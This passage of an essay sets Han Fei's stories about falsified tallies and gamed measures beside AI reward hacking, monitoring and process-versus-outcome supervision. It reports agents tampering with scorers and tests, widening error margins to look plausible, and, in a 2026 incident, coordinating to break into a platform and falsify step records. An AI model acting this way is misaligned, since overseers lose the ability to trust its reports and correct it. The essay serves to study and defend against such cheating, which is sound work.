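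Tian Ying then said that the ministers had worked on these matters day and night all year, and that they would feel encouraged if the king gave them a single evening. The king agreed and soon fell asleep. The clerks took out their knives and scraped the figures off the tallies.

Tian Ying defeated the inspection by supplying every record at once and cutting the time for reading them from the few days the adviser had proposed to one evening. An AI agent can do much the same by accident. If the postage agent returns a forty-page report and mentions the one failed test on page thirty-one, the shop's owner may release the faulty code even if every sentence in the report is true.

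Han Fei concludes that the disorder began when the king heard the accounts himself. In chapter 6 he argues more generally that a ruler who inspects every office in person will run out of time and strength. If the ruler relies on his eyes, officials will improve how things look, and if he relies on his ears, they will improve how things sound. In chapter 38 Han Fei criticizes Zichan, a minister who heard fear instead of grief in a widow's wailing and discovered that she had strangled her husband. Han Fei objects that a state will catch very few criminals if it catches only those its minister happens to overhear. He says that even a master archer cannot hit every sparrow that flies past, but a large enough net will catch them all.

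The king in this story tried to hear all the accounts and left them within reach of the people they might incriminate, so the story doesn't show that a ruler should never look at accounts. If there were 6,000 tallies and each took a minute, hearing them all would take 100 hours. He could instead have spent five hours checking 60 tallies chosen at random, taking five minutes to compare each with the matching half held by someone else. If the clerks had falsified one tally in twenty, he would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one false tally.

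### Whether a very good figure proves fraud

An overseer who can check only a few reports will be tempted to start with the ones that look too good. Li Ke (Li Dui in some editions) went further and dismissed the magistrate of Kuxing over his large income. He called it "hollow revenue" and compared it to talk that pleases the listener but has no substance.

In chapter 37, Han Fei lists honest causes besides good farming, trade and thrift. A magistrate can keep minor projects from taking men away from the fields and women from their looms. People can produce more with less work by judging terrain well and using boats, carts and machines. Han Fei attributes all of this to human effort. Good weather is another cause because it can bring a rich harvest without any additional land.

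Most of these causes leave traces outside the magistrate's accounts. If the weather was good, the neighbouring counties should have done well too. Trade brings merchants and tolls, and an inspector can count carts and looms. Han Fei also argues that if the magistrate really was crooked, Li Ke should have stopped him before the money reached the annual accounts.

How much suspicion a high figure deserves depends on how common fraud is. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 magistrates falsify their income. Of these, 60% report a very high figure, while 10% of the honest ones really have such a good year. That makes 30 false reports and 95 true ones, so a governor who dismisses everyone with a very high figure will be right 24% of the time. If *b* is the share who falsify, the chance that a very high figure is false is

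0.6*b* / (0.6*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

| Share of magistrates who falsify | Chance that a very high figure is false |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% |

An inspection can change the chance of fraud considerably. If inspectors find no honest cause in 90% of the false cases and 20% of the true ones, the governor is left with 27 false reports and 19 true ones. The chance that a remaining report is false is then 59%, up from 24%, which is enough to justify a full audit but hardly a dismissal.

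The share of officials who cheat also depends on what the overseer rewards. If giving a title to someone like Wang Cheng persuades enough officials to cheat that the share rises from 5% to 20%, a high figure that would probably have been true is now probably false. But punishing high figures, as Li Ke did, teaches honest magistrates to hide a good year.

### Agents that claim more than they did

The rate of cheating varies just as widely among AI agents. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents' abilities and behaviour, reported cheating by OpenAI's model o3 in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. Some of the cheating on the research problems involved tampering with the scoring program. One likely reason for the higher rate on these problems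 is that the model could see exactly how they were scored. An overseer who applied the rate from one set to the other would be wrong by a factor of about forty.

The share of passes that are false also depends on how hard the jobs are. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass on 5% of jobs, regardless of difficulty. If it honestly completes another 80%, about 6% of its passes are false. If the jobs are so hard that it honestly completes only 10%, a third of its passes are false, even though it cheats just as often. This may partly explain why, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The summary is second-hand, so the number is best treated as approximate.

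*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one version of the harder tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Agents cheated in ways such as editing the tests or writing code that recognized a test and returned the expected result.

An agent can make a false report without lying. Park and Choi's website agent, which reported improvements whether or not sign-ups rose, may just have judged its own work poorly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) deals with this by rating incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and one for what it did to hide this, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent that openly edits a test would score high on the first and low on the second.

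According to URIBurner, about 25 of the 44 incidents that METR analysed for its risk report involved deception, and 5 could have fooled someone who looked closely. The same page describes an example from one of Anthropic's reports on its models, in which an agent cheated on a task and then widened the margin of error on its answer so that it would "look plausible" to a human reviewer. Reviewers who look only for results that are too good can miss this kind of cheating, because a careful cheat reports results that are good but believable.

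### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

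Most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon found a way to produce the expected answer without doing the work. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their steps and reject such an answer, so they began researching how to alter the record. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all on a small scale.

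An overseer who starts reading an agent's steps therefore gives the agent a reason to falsify them, just as a ruler who starts reading tallies gives his clerks a reason to alter them. In this case, the expectation that the steps would be read was reason enough. Overseers can still read the steps, but they should keep the record where the agent cannot change it. The agents altered some logs within their reach, but the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the source of the investigators' own records.

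Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents seemed motivated to deceive the scorer, and only rarely to deceive people. But a false entry misleads a human reader whether or not the agent meant it to.

Like the king of Qi, the investigators had more records than they could read closely themselves. They had about 1,300 extremely long records and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The false entries they saw were easy to notice, but the agents under investigation may also have made subtler ones that the readers missed. The 7% is therefore a minimum.

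### What to look for, and what it costs

No single sign separates false reports from true ones, because honest work produces all of them now and then.

| Sign | How honest work can produce it | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The result is far better than other agents' | The agent found a better method | Run hidden tests |
| The agent changed a test | The test was wrong | Run the original test and read the change |
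| The report mentions an action that the log lacks | The logging failed | Inspect the files or database |
| The measurements are all round numbers | The agent rounded them for the reader | Ask for the raw output |
| Two copies of a record differ | One copy was incomplete | Compare both with a third source |

Suppose agents finish 1,000 jobs for the online shop and 10 of the reports are false. A sign that appears in 8 of those 10 jobs and in 5% of the honest ones will flag about 58 jobs, 50 of them honest. At half an hour each, the owner spends 29 hours to find 8 false reports. If she investigates only when two such signs appear together, and the signs are independent, she reviews about 9 jobs and finds 6 of the false reports. That saves about 24 hours but misses two more false reports. If the mistake is a wrong postage charge, the time saved is probably worth the extra misses. For code that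 handles customers' card details, she might prefer to spend the extra 24 hours.

In practice, warning signs are seldom independent. A single logging failure can both remove an action from the log and make two copies of the record differ, so the second alarm adds little evidence to the first. The owner can measure her false alarm rate by running the checks on old jobs she has already verified.

Having an AI system read the agent's steps reduces the cost of each review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. AI monitors in Zhong and colleagues' experiments caught 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects, where an agent can give a plausible reason for almost any change.

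False alarms waste time, and they do further harm if the owner punishes the agent for them. The coding model in *hacktrace* probably stopped submitting solutions because it had been penalized for honest code. The owner should therefore check an alarm before penalizing the agent, as should have happened at Kuxing.

The owner can catch false reports, with almost no false alarms, by planting a job that is impossible to do honestly. If she asks for a repair that satisfies two contradictory tests and the agent reports that both pass, she knows something is wrong without reading any code. She pays for the wasted work, and she has to be sure that the job really is impossible. She should also run it in a sealed copy of the shop, since impossible jobs started the trouble in July. The agent also needs an honest alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and refer an impossible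 task to a person, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

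## Finding results that meet the measure but defeat its purpose

An overseer who caught every forged figure could still reward bad work. The grain in the storehouse can be real and every tally can match while the farmers who grew it go hungry. In chapter 33 of the *Han Feizi*, a magistrate produces such a result on purpose.

### Ximen Bao's two years at Ye

Marquis Wen of Wei (a different state from Mi Zixia's) put Ximen Bao in charge of the county of Ye. As Han Fei tells it, Ximen was completely honest and made no private profit. But he neglected the marquis's attendants, who banded together to speak ill of him. When he submitted his accounts at the end of the year, the marquis took away his seal of office.

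Ximen asked for the seal back. He said that he had not known how to govern Ye before but now he did, and that the marquis could execute him if he failed again. The marquis gave in. Ximen then taxed the people heavily and worked hard to please the attendants. When he brought in the next accounts, the marquis came out to meet him and bowed. Ximen told him that he had governed Ye for the marquis and lost his seal, then governed it for the attendants and received a bow. He said he could not go on and handed in the seal. The marquis refused to take it, admitted that he had not understood Ximen before, and asked him to govern Ye on his behalf.

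Han Fei doesn't mention what the people of Ye thought of paying for this lesson.

The review failed partly because it measured revenue, which heavy taxes raise, at least for a while. The marquis apparently had no figure for what the farmers had left to live on. The review also failed because the marquis relied on his attendants for reports on Ximen, and Ximen had won them over.

Correcting one fault would not have corrected the other. If the marquis had sent the attendants away and relied only on the revenue figures, he would probably still have preferred the year of heavy taxes. If he had kept the attendants and added a count of families leaving Ye, the attendants could have blamed the departures on bad weather. Han Fei cares more about the attendants. Just before this story, he mentions two men who spent gold and jade to get office because their rulers listened to attendants instead of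 looking for themselves.

Han Fei discusses poorly chosen measures in chapter 43. Shang Yang's law offered a soldier a post worth fifty bushels for taking one enemy head, and a post worth a hundred for taking two. Han Fei argues that if a law made such men doctors and carpenters, houses would go unfinished and the sick would not recover. Even an accurate count of heads would show only that a man was strong and brave, while the post required knowledge and skill.

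### The slender waists of Chu

In chapter 7, Han Fei warns that subordinates adapt to whatever their ruler visibly likes. King Ling of Chu liked slender waists, and his country filled with people who starved themselves and really did have slender waists.

In a more gruesome case from chapter 36, Duke Huan of Qi had tasted everything except human flesh, so his cook, Yi Ya, steamed his own son's head and served it to him. The duke was also jealous about his harem, so another servant, Shu Diao, castrated himself to be allowed to run it. The duke's dying minister, Guan Zhong, urged him to dismiss both men. Han Fei thinks this was poor advice, because others like them would keep arriving as long as the duke rewarded people for indulging his tastes.

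Han Fei's remedy is for the ruler to hide his tastes. In chapter 34 he quotes Shen Buhai, who says that if a ruler shows his desires, people will use them as bait. An expert on shooting birds similarly tells a king of Qi that a hunter has only two eyes, while the birds watch him with dozens. A ruler's country watches him with ten thousand, so he needs good cover. After an adviser compared an indiscreet ruler to a jade cup with no bottom, Marquis Zhao of Hán slept alone whenever he was planning something important, in case he talked in his sleep.

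Hiding a preference is difficult, as the Duke of Xue showed when he used a gift of jade earrings to discover which woman his king preferred. Hiding it also gives people a reason to investigate. Shen Buhai says that if a ruler shows no desires, people will watch him to find out what he wants. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they broke into another company's platform mainly to learn how a test scored them.

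Gongyi Xiu, a chancellor of Lu, loved fish, and people all over the country competed to buy him some. He refused them all. He explained that if he accepted, he would owe favours, bend the law and lose his post, and then he would have no fish. His taste did no harm, even though everyone knew about it, because nobody could gain anything by satisfying it.

### What the agent still has to know

If a ruler keeps what he wants secret, people can't do it. Tax collectors once asked Zhao Jianzi, a nobleman of Jin, whether to tax lightly or heavily. He told them to do neither, which was so vague that it left them free to choose the rate. An adviser later told him that his country was "full in the middle", which pleased him until the adviser explained that the treasury was empty, the people were hungry and the crooked officials in between were rich.

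Contradictory signals are no better. Han Fei describes a carriage driver whose horses had sharp hooks in front of them and a goad behind. The hooks stopped them from going forward and the goad stabbed them when they backed away, so they bolted sideways. Han Fei compares this driver to a ruler who promotes a man for his honesty and then dismisses him for not getting on with the attendants. This is roughly what happened to Ximen Bao.

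In chapter 38, Han Fei says a ruler should publish the law in written documents, so that even the humblest people know about it. But he should hide his "technique", meaning his methods for comparing evidence and controlling ministers, even from those closest to him.

This distinction also seems sensible for AI agents. The owner of the online shop should tell her agent exactly what counts as a correct charge for a foreign parcel, but not reveal the twenty orders she will use as a hidden test or her guess about the cause. If she writes that she is sure the currency conversion is wrong, an agent trained to please people may find something to change there. She will get a more useful answer by asking where the fault is.

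### Ten hours and two tasks

Han Fei quotes a saying that nobody can draw a square with the left hand while drawing a circle with the right. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) summarizes their finding that agents move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

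Suppose a magistrate has ten hours to divide between digging canals and maintaining dykes. His superior can count the fields that a canal waters, but can't see whether the core of a dyke is sound. Each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before, and *h* hours on it are worth 10*h* − *h*²/2 to the county. The magistrate cares about the county, so without a bonus he spends five hours on each task.

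Now his superior offers him a bonus of *b* for every hour's work on canals. He moves hours from the dykes to the canals until one more hour is worth the same to him on either task. With *x* hours on canals and 10 − *x* on dykes, this happens when

10 − *x* + *b* = *x*, which gives *x* = 5 + *b*/2.

| Bonus per canal hour | Hours on canals | Hours on dykes | Value to the county |
|---|---|---|---|
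| 0 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 74 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 71 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

The loss is *b*²/4, so doubling the bonus makes it four times as large. At a bonus of 10, the county has excellent canals and nobody looks after the dykes. A magistrate who did not care about the county and found both tasks equally tiring would abandon the dykes if offered any bonus, however small.

The bonus only does harm here because the magistrate already works all ten hours. If he were lazy and spent three hours on each task, the county would get 51. A bonus that made him work seven hours on canals and three on dykes would raise this to 71, but one that made him spend ten hours on canals and none on dykes would lower it to 50. A weak incentive is therefore better than a strong one when the unmeasured work matters, competes with the measured work for time, and would get done reasonably well without a bonus.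 Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the work. An employer can also split the job, paying one person a large bonus for the canals and another a fixed wage for the dykes.

### Weaker rewards in training

AI developers often weaken the reward too. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual method of training on human preferences maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. A number, β, sets the size of the penalty.

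Suppose a judge scores flattering answers 0.9 and accurate but unwelcome ones 0.6, and the model flatters 10% of the time before training. If these are its only two kinds of answer, the best mixture under the formula multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.3/β). Lowering β increases the pressure to satisfy the judge, so the same bias in the judge produces more flattery. Flattery rises to 23% of answers when β is 0.3, 69% when it is 0.1, and more than 99.9% when it is 0.03.

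A large penalty also slows down improvements that people want, so it works best when the judge is poor or the original model is already good. Wang and colleagues note that high scores tend to go with real quality early in training, but that this stops being true as the model moves towards unusual answers that the judge has little experience of. Stopping training early therefore has some of the same benefit as a penalty. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

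### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking is an equilibrium rather than a bug, because an agent that responds to its incentives will settle into reward hacking however its developers train it. They begin with four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher would deny: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are limited.

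They then describe what drives the agent. If a quality has true importance *w* and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*, the agent gives it a weight of

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent rather than the overseer's real aims. An unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ)*w*. From this they prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the overseer would choose, at least when every quality receives some effort, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been.

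The proof works, but it needs an assumption beyond the four, that the score gives no weight at all to unmeasured qualities. Suppose an overseer values accuracy and clarity equally, and a judge who can recognize both scores each answer by their sum. The evaluation has one dimension and quality has two, yet an agent that maximizes the score does exactly what the overseer wants. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction. That does no harm if the direction is right, and their own formula for the overseer's aims is also a single number. The extra assumption is often realistic, because judges do miss things, but experiments are needed to find out how much a particular judge misses.

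They also assume that extra effort on a measured quality always earns more. A test suite's score, however, can't exceed full marks. If the magistrate's superior pays the canal bonus for only the first five hours, the magistrate spends five hours on each task however large the bonus is. To set that limit, the superior has to know roughly how much canal work is enough. An agent with no concern for the unmeasured work would stop working once it reached the limit.

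Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

Their practical proposal is less secure. They would calculate an index for each quality by dividing the agent's weight by the true weight. They state that a measured quality receives too much effort whenever its index is above 1, provided effort is equally productive everywhere. This doesn't follow, because qualities compete for the same hours. If three equally important qualities have reward weights of 9, 1.2 and 0, and λ is one half, their indices are 5, 1.1 and 0.5. If output grows with the square root of effort, an agent with ten hours spends about 9.4, 0.5 and 0.1 hours on them, although the overseer would want about 3.3 on each. The second quality gets far too little effort even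 though its index is above 1. The index ranks the three correctly, but a developer who looked only for values below 1 would notice the neglect of the third quality and miss that of the second.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, since every pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, ten tools mean at least 55 things to check, and a hundred mean 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91% to 10%. But one check of the final postage could expose a fault in any of dozens of pairs, and many pairs may hardly matter, so harm may grow more slowly than the number of unchecked items. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same model more tools and measuring qualities left out of its evaluation, but the paper reports no such experiment.

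### Visible tests and agreeable judges

Experiments have shown agents meeting the measure but missing its purpose. GPT-5 often passed Zhong and colleagues' tests, which contradicted the written instructions, by disregarding those instructions. SpecBench found a gap between coding agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

The gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests gives a minimum for the number of false successes. If an agent passes the visible tests on 90% of jobs and the hidden ones on 60%, at least 30% of all jobs pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. That means at least a third of the jobs that looked finished were not.

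The gap may exist because the agent wrote its code to fit the visible tests, or because the hidden tests are harder. The shop could find out which by giving the agent some jobs with no visible tests. If it still passes 60% of the hidden tests, seeing tests has made its work look better without changing it. If it passes 70%, seeing tests has made its work worse.

Han Fei distrusted what people do in view of the ruler for a similar reason. He observes in chapter 38 that everyone behaves solemnly in a great hall, while even men famous for their virtue relax when alone in a private room. A ruler who watches people only where they are on their best behaviour will not learn how they really act.

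A judge's opinion can mislead in the same way as a visible test. Wang and colleagues call traits such as length and deference "survivor features", meaning that they still affect a score after training has reduced many human preferences to one number. These traits are easier to produce than better reasoning. Wang and Huang describe raters who can't easily tell an answer that is correct but uncomfortable from one that is wrong but pleasing. If raters prefer the pleasing one, training will produce flattery that nobody asked for.

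A strict judge can make the same kind of mistake. Park and Choi's judge rejected website changes by default, yet it still approved many that reduced sign-ups. The experiment showed how far a judge's approval can be from the result its owner wants, though it didn't measure flattery. The marquis could at least replace attendants who gave praise in return for favours. An AI judge that prefers long, agreeable answers does so without receiving favours, and a replacement trained on similar data may well do the same.

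### Choosing a remedy

The magistrate's superior can correct this by measuring work on dykes too, but only if the bonuses for the two tasks are about the same. If he learns to inspect the cores of dykes and pays the same bonus for both tasks, the magistrate returns to five hours on each. If he pays 10 for each hour on canals and 4 for each hour on dykes, the magistrate still neglects the dykes, spending eight hours on canals and two on dykes.

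The new measure must also be close to the purpose. In chapter 33, Han Xuanzi, a nobleman of Jin, complains that his horses get plenty of beans and grain but stay thin. His adviser replies that they would be fat if the groom fed them all of it. Han Xuanzi should have been checking the condition of the horses rather than the amount of feed.

Changing the measure can take less effort than adding another, but the timing matters. If the superior announces that he will reward work on canals this year and dykes next year, at 10 an hour, the magistrate will neglect dykes this year and canals next year. Suppose instead that the superior announces that he will inspect only one of the two, and tosses a coin to decide which after the work is finished. Each hour on either task then earns an average of 5, and the magistrate again divides his time equally. This follows Han Fei's advice about law and technique,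 since the rule is public and the choice stays hidden. It fails if the superior cannot inspect dykes, because the magistrate will soon realize that only canals are ever inspected.

Delayed assessment helps when the damage takes time to appear, as it would have at Ye. Suppose an honest magistrate collects 600 measures of grain every year, while a harsh one collects 900 in his first year but drives away a quarter of his taxpayers each year. The harsh magistrate's revenue falls to 675 and then 506, so he looks better in the first two annual reviews and worse in the third. If the ruler compares total revenue, the harsh magistrate stays ahead until the fifth year, and by then he may have moved to a better post. The ruler could hold back part of the reward until the later figures arrive. Similarly, the shop could wait a month for refunds before finally approving a repair. But training an agent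 takes thousands of scored attempts, and few developers can wait a month for each.

Complaints can arrive sooner, and they come from people who know what the accounts leave out. Chu Shaosun, a Han dynasty scholar who added material to the *Shiji*, tells a different story about Ximen Bao. When Ximen arrived at Ye and asked the elders what made people suffer, they told him that local officials collected several million cash a year to find the river god a wife. The officials spent 200,000 or 300,000 of it on the wedding and shared the rest with the shamans. The bride, a girl from a poor family, floated down the river on a bed until she sank, and families with daughters were fleeing. Ximen went to the next wedding and said the bride was not pretty enough. He told the chief shaman to ask the god for more time and had her thrown into the river. He had several others thrown in after her, and nobody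 at Ye proposed a wedding again.

A ruler who wants people to report such things has to treat them well when they do. In chapter 38, Duke Mu of Lu asks two men about someone's bad behaviour. One declines to discuss it. The other lists three faults the duke had never heard of, and the duke thinks less of him for it. Han Fei thinks this attitude is why a powerful family could dominate the dukes of Lu for three generations without anyone warning them.

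Complaints still need checking, since Ximen lost his seal because the attendants complained about him. Complaints may also come only from people who lose by a mistake. Suppose the shop's agent overcharges 50 customers for foreign parcels and undercharges another 50. If a fifth of the overcharged customers complain and none of the others do, the owner hears about ten mistakes, all of them overcharges. If she judged the agent by complaints, it could earn a perfect record by undercharging everybody.

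People also sometimes complain about hardships that come before the benefits. In Chu Shaosun's story, Ximen next made the people of Ye dig twelve canals, which brought river water to all their fields. During the digging, they found the work a burden and did not want to do it. A ruler who relied only on what they said then would have stopped the project, so he would have needed to ask them again after the first harvest.

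## Deciding when to judge the steps as well as the result

Some faults in an AI agent's work, like loose rubble inside a finished dyke, are easier to see in the steps than in the result. This is the main attraction of process-based supervision, but the supervisor must know what a good step looks like and have time to watch. Han Fei's ruler mostly avoided this work by checking only what an official had promised, what he achieved and whether he stayed within the limits of his office.

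### The case for judging steps

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought, a research organisation interested in using AI for scientific literature reviews, argued for judging steps. Its argument has three premises.

The first is that many important tasks produce no results to learn from, or produce them too late. A developer can quickly find out whether people keep watching a video, but not whether a vaccine has unexpected effects thirty years later. If AI systems learn only from results, they will improve faster at holding people's attention than at long-range forecasting or policy.

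The second premise is that people can judge such tasks by their parts. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and modules well. Nobody can go back and check when the first stone tools were made, but archaeologists trust their dates because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment.

The third is that capable systems will eventually game any measure of results. A system under enough pressure to score well will corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score. Ought thinks a system may avoid this if each of its parts has a role that people understand.

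The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is weaker than the telescope example suggests, because engineers could test many of the parts before launch and so relied on results as well as reasoning. Small errors also add up. If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only 67%. The third premise partly moves the problem from the result to the steps, since an agent rewarded for good-looking steps has a reason to make its steps look good.

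Ought expects most systems to mix the two approaches. Its example is a business adviser that imitates decisions people approve in advance, then uses a forecast of long-term results to choose among options that look equally good. Ought also predicted that developers would find it hard to resist training on results. They can nearly always improve one overall score by adjusting all of a system's parts together, but the parts then no longer have separate roles that anyone can check.

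### The limit of the overseer's understanding

An agent that earns rewards only for steps its overseer approves of has no reason to take good steps that she would not recognize as good. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI system designing an aeroplane. The system proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an overseer who has not followed the design can't know that.

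The agent is trying to please her rather than finish the aeroplane, so she can't just check that the email is reasonable. She has to pick the one useful proposal out of thousands that look much like it, and to do this reliably, she might have to redo much of the project herself.

The essay also mentions a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Strong players said that if they had played moves in its style, "our teachers would slap our wrists". A program that learned only from those teachers' approval would probably not have played such moves.

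This ceiling is higher when good steps are much easier to recognize than to find. A programmer may need only a minute to confirm a fault that took the agent an hour to find, and the agent can help by explaining its reasons. Explanations help less when the reasons for a step come from months of earlier work. The essay acknowledges that judging steps might not worsen results, and might even improve them, with the systems of its time, but predicts that it will worsen them greatly as AI becomes more capable.

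### Two experiments on mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on a set of school math problems. The researchers trained one version of a language model on full solutions written by people. They showed another version five worked examples and had it produce its own attempts. They then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer and repeated the procedure.

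| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models got nearly the same number of answers right, but the model that learned from final answers was more often right for the wrong reason. When asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12. The people who checked the steps often disagreed, so the difference in the last column is uncertain. If a step counts as wrong only when both checkers said so, the figures are 7.9% for the model that learned from final answers and 4.8% for the other, compared with 31.7% and 18.0% if one checker is enough.

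Training on answers also took far less human effort, because a final answer is a few characters long and a worked solution takes a person several sentences to write.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a program that scores attempts, to predict only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer itself. When they used its scores to train the model that had been given only final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a bad step usually spoils the answer, whereas manipulating a customer may well raise the customer's satisfaction score.

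Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and much more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were right, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

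The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the difference in their performance could not be attributed to the labels alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, probably because step labels show where the mistake is. A label that marks a whole ten-step solution wrong doesn't show which step contains the first mistake. The researchers think Uesato's team found a tie earlier because it had relatively few step labels.

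These results don't settle how to train an agent. Lightman's team used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the program that wrote them, so that program couldn't learn to exploit a flawed judge. Their scoring method would also work badly on long jobs. They multiplied the chances that each step was right, so ten steps at 99% score about 90%, but five hundred score less than 1%. The method would therefore favour whichever agent took the fewest steps.

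### The turn to checkable answers

Much of the field nevertheless moved towards rewarding results. DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason largely through verifiable rewards. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has become increasingly important in training language models since DeepSeek-R1's success.

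The work each method requires helps to explain the change. A program can compare a million answers with the right ones overnight, while people had to read the 75,000 solutions step by step. Developers can automate step labels by restarting a solution many times from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer, but this takes a lot of computing. It can also label a wrong step as good, because a later step may happen to correct the mistake.

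### When step rewards teach the wrong habit

A developer can reward the final result and add smaller rewards for steps along the way. This gives the agent more to learn from, but the extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest overall.

In a two-step version of the shop's postage repair, the agent can either edit the line of code most likely to be at fault and then finish the repair, or reproduce the fault first and then repair it. An AI judge scores each step for visible progress.

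| First step | Score for step 1 | Score for step 2 | Total score | Chance that the repair works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at once | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Reproduce the fault | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 90% |

Reproducing the fault first looks like slow progress to the judge, so an agent that maximizes the total score edits at once and fails half the time. None of the judge's scores is absurd on its own, but together they wrongly rank editing at once above reproducing the fault first.

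Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the condition for avoiding this. Let *h* be everything that has happened in the job so far. Training on step rewards is sure to preserve the best final behaviour only if, for every *h*,

*A*<sub>steps</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *A*<sub>result</sub>(*h*),

where *A*<sub>steps</sub>(*h*) is the set of next actions that can lead to the highest total step reward, and *A*<sub>result</sub>(*h*) is the set that can lead to the best expected result. Every action that is best by the first standard must also be best by the second. In the postage example, the first set contains only "edit at once" and the second only "reproduce the fault".

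An older technique, potential-based shaping, meets the condition. The judge estimates the chance of success before the job and after each step, and each step's reward is the change in the estimate. For the last step, the actual result, 1 or 0, replaces the final estimate. Suppose the judge starts at 0.6, then badly overrates the quick edit at 0.95 and underrates the careful plan's first step, reproducing the fault, at 0.7. The rewards for these first steps are 0.35 and 0.10. The quick edit works half the time and the careful plan 90% of the time, so the average rewards for their second steps are 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45 and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20. The totals, −0.10 and 0.30, put the plans in the right order despite the judge's errors, because the middle estimate always cancels out.

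It cancels only if the agent counts the later reward in full. If training counts the second step at a fraction *g* of its value, the quick edit is worth 0.35 − 0.45*g* and the careful plan is worth 0.10 + 0.20*g*, so the quick edit looks better whenever *g* is below about 0.38.

Wu and colleagues saw the effect of short-sightedness in a simulated task, in which a model was penalized for consulting tools before guessing a hidden answer. When they rewarded only the final result, the model's choices came closest to those of an ideal planner. When they rewarded only immediate progress, its choices came closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. As they gave more credit for later progress, the model switched from the one-step pattern to the planner's when later progress counted for between 50% and 70% of its value. The task was small and the researchers could calculate the ideal plan exactly,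 which is rarely possible in real work.

Shaping also needs a final result to correct the judge's estimates, so it can speed up training on the postage repair but can't help with a thirty-year forecast, the kind of task for which Ought most wanted to judge steps.

### Step checking from final answers alone

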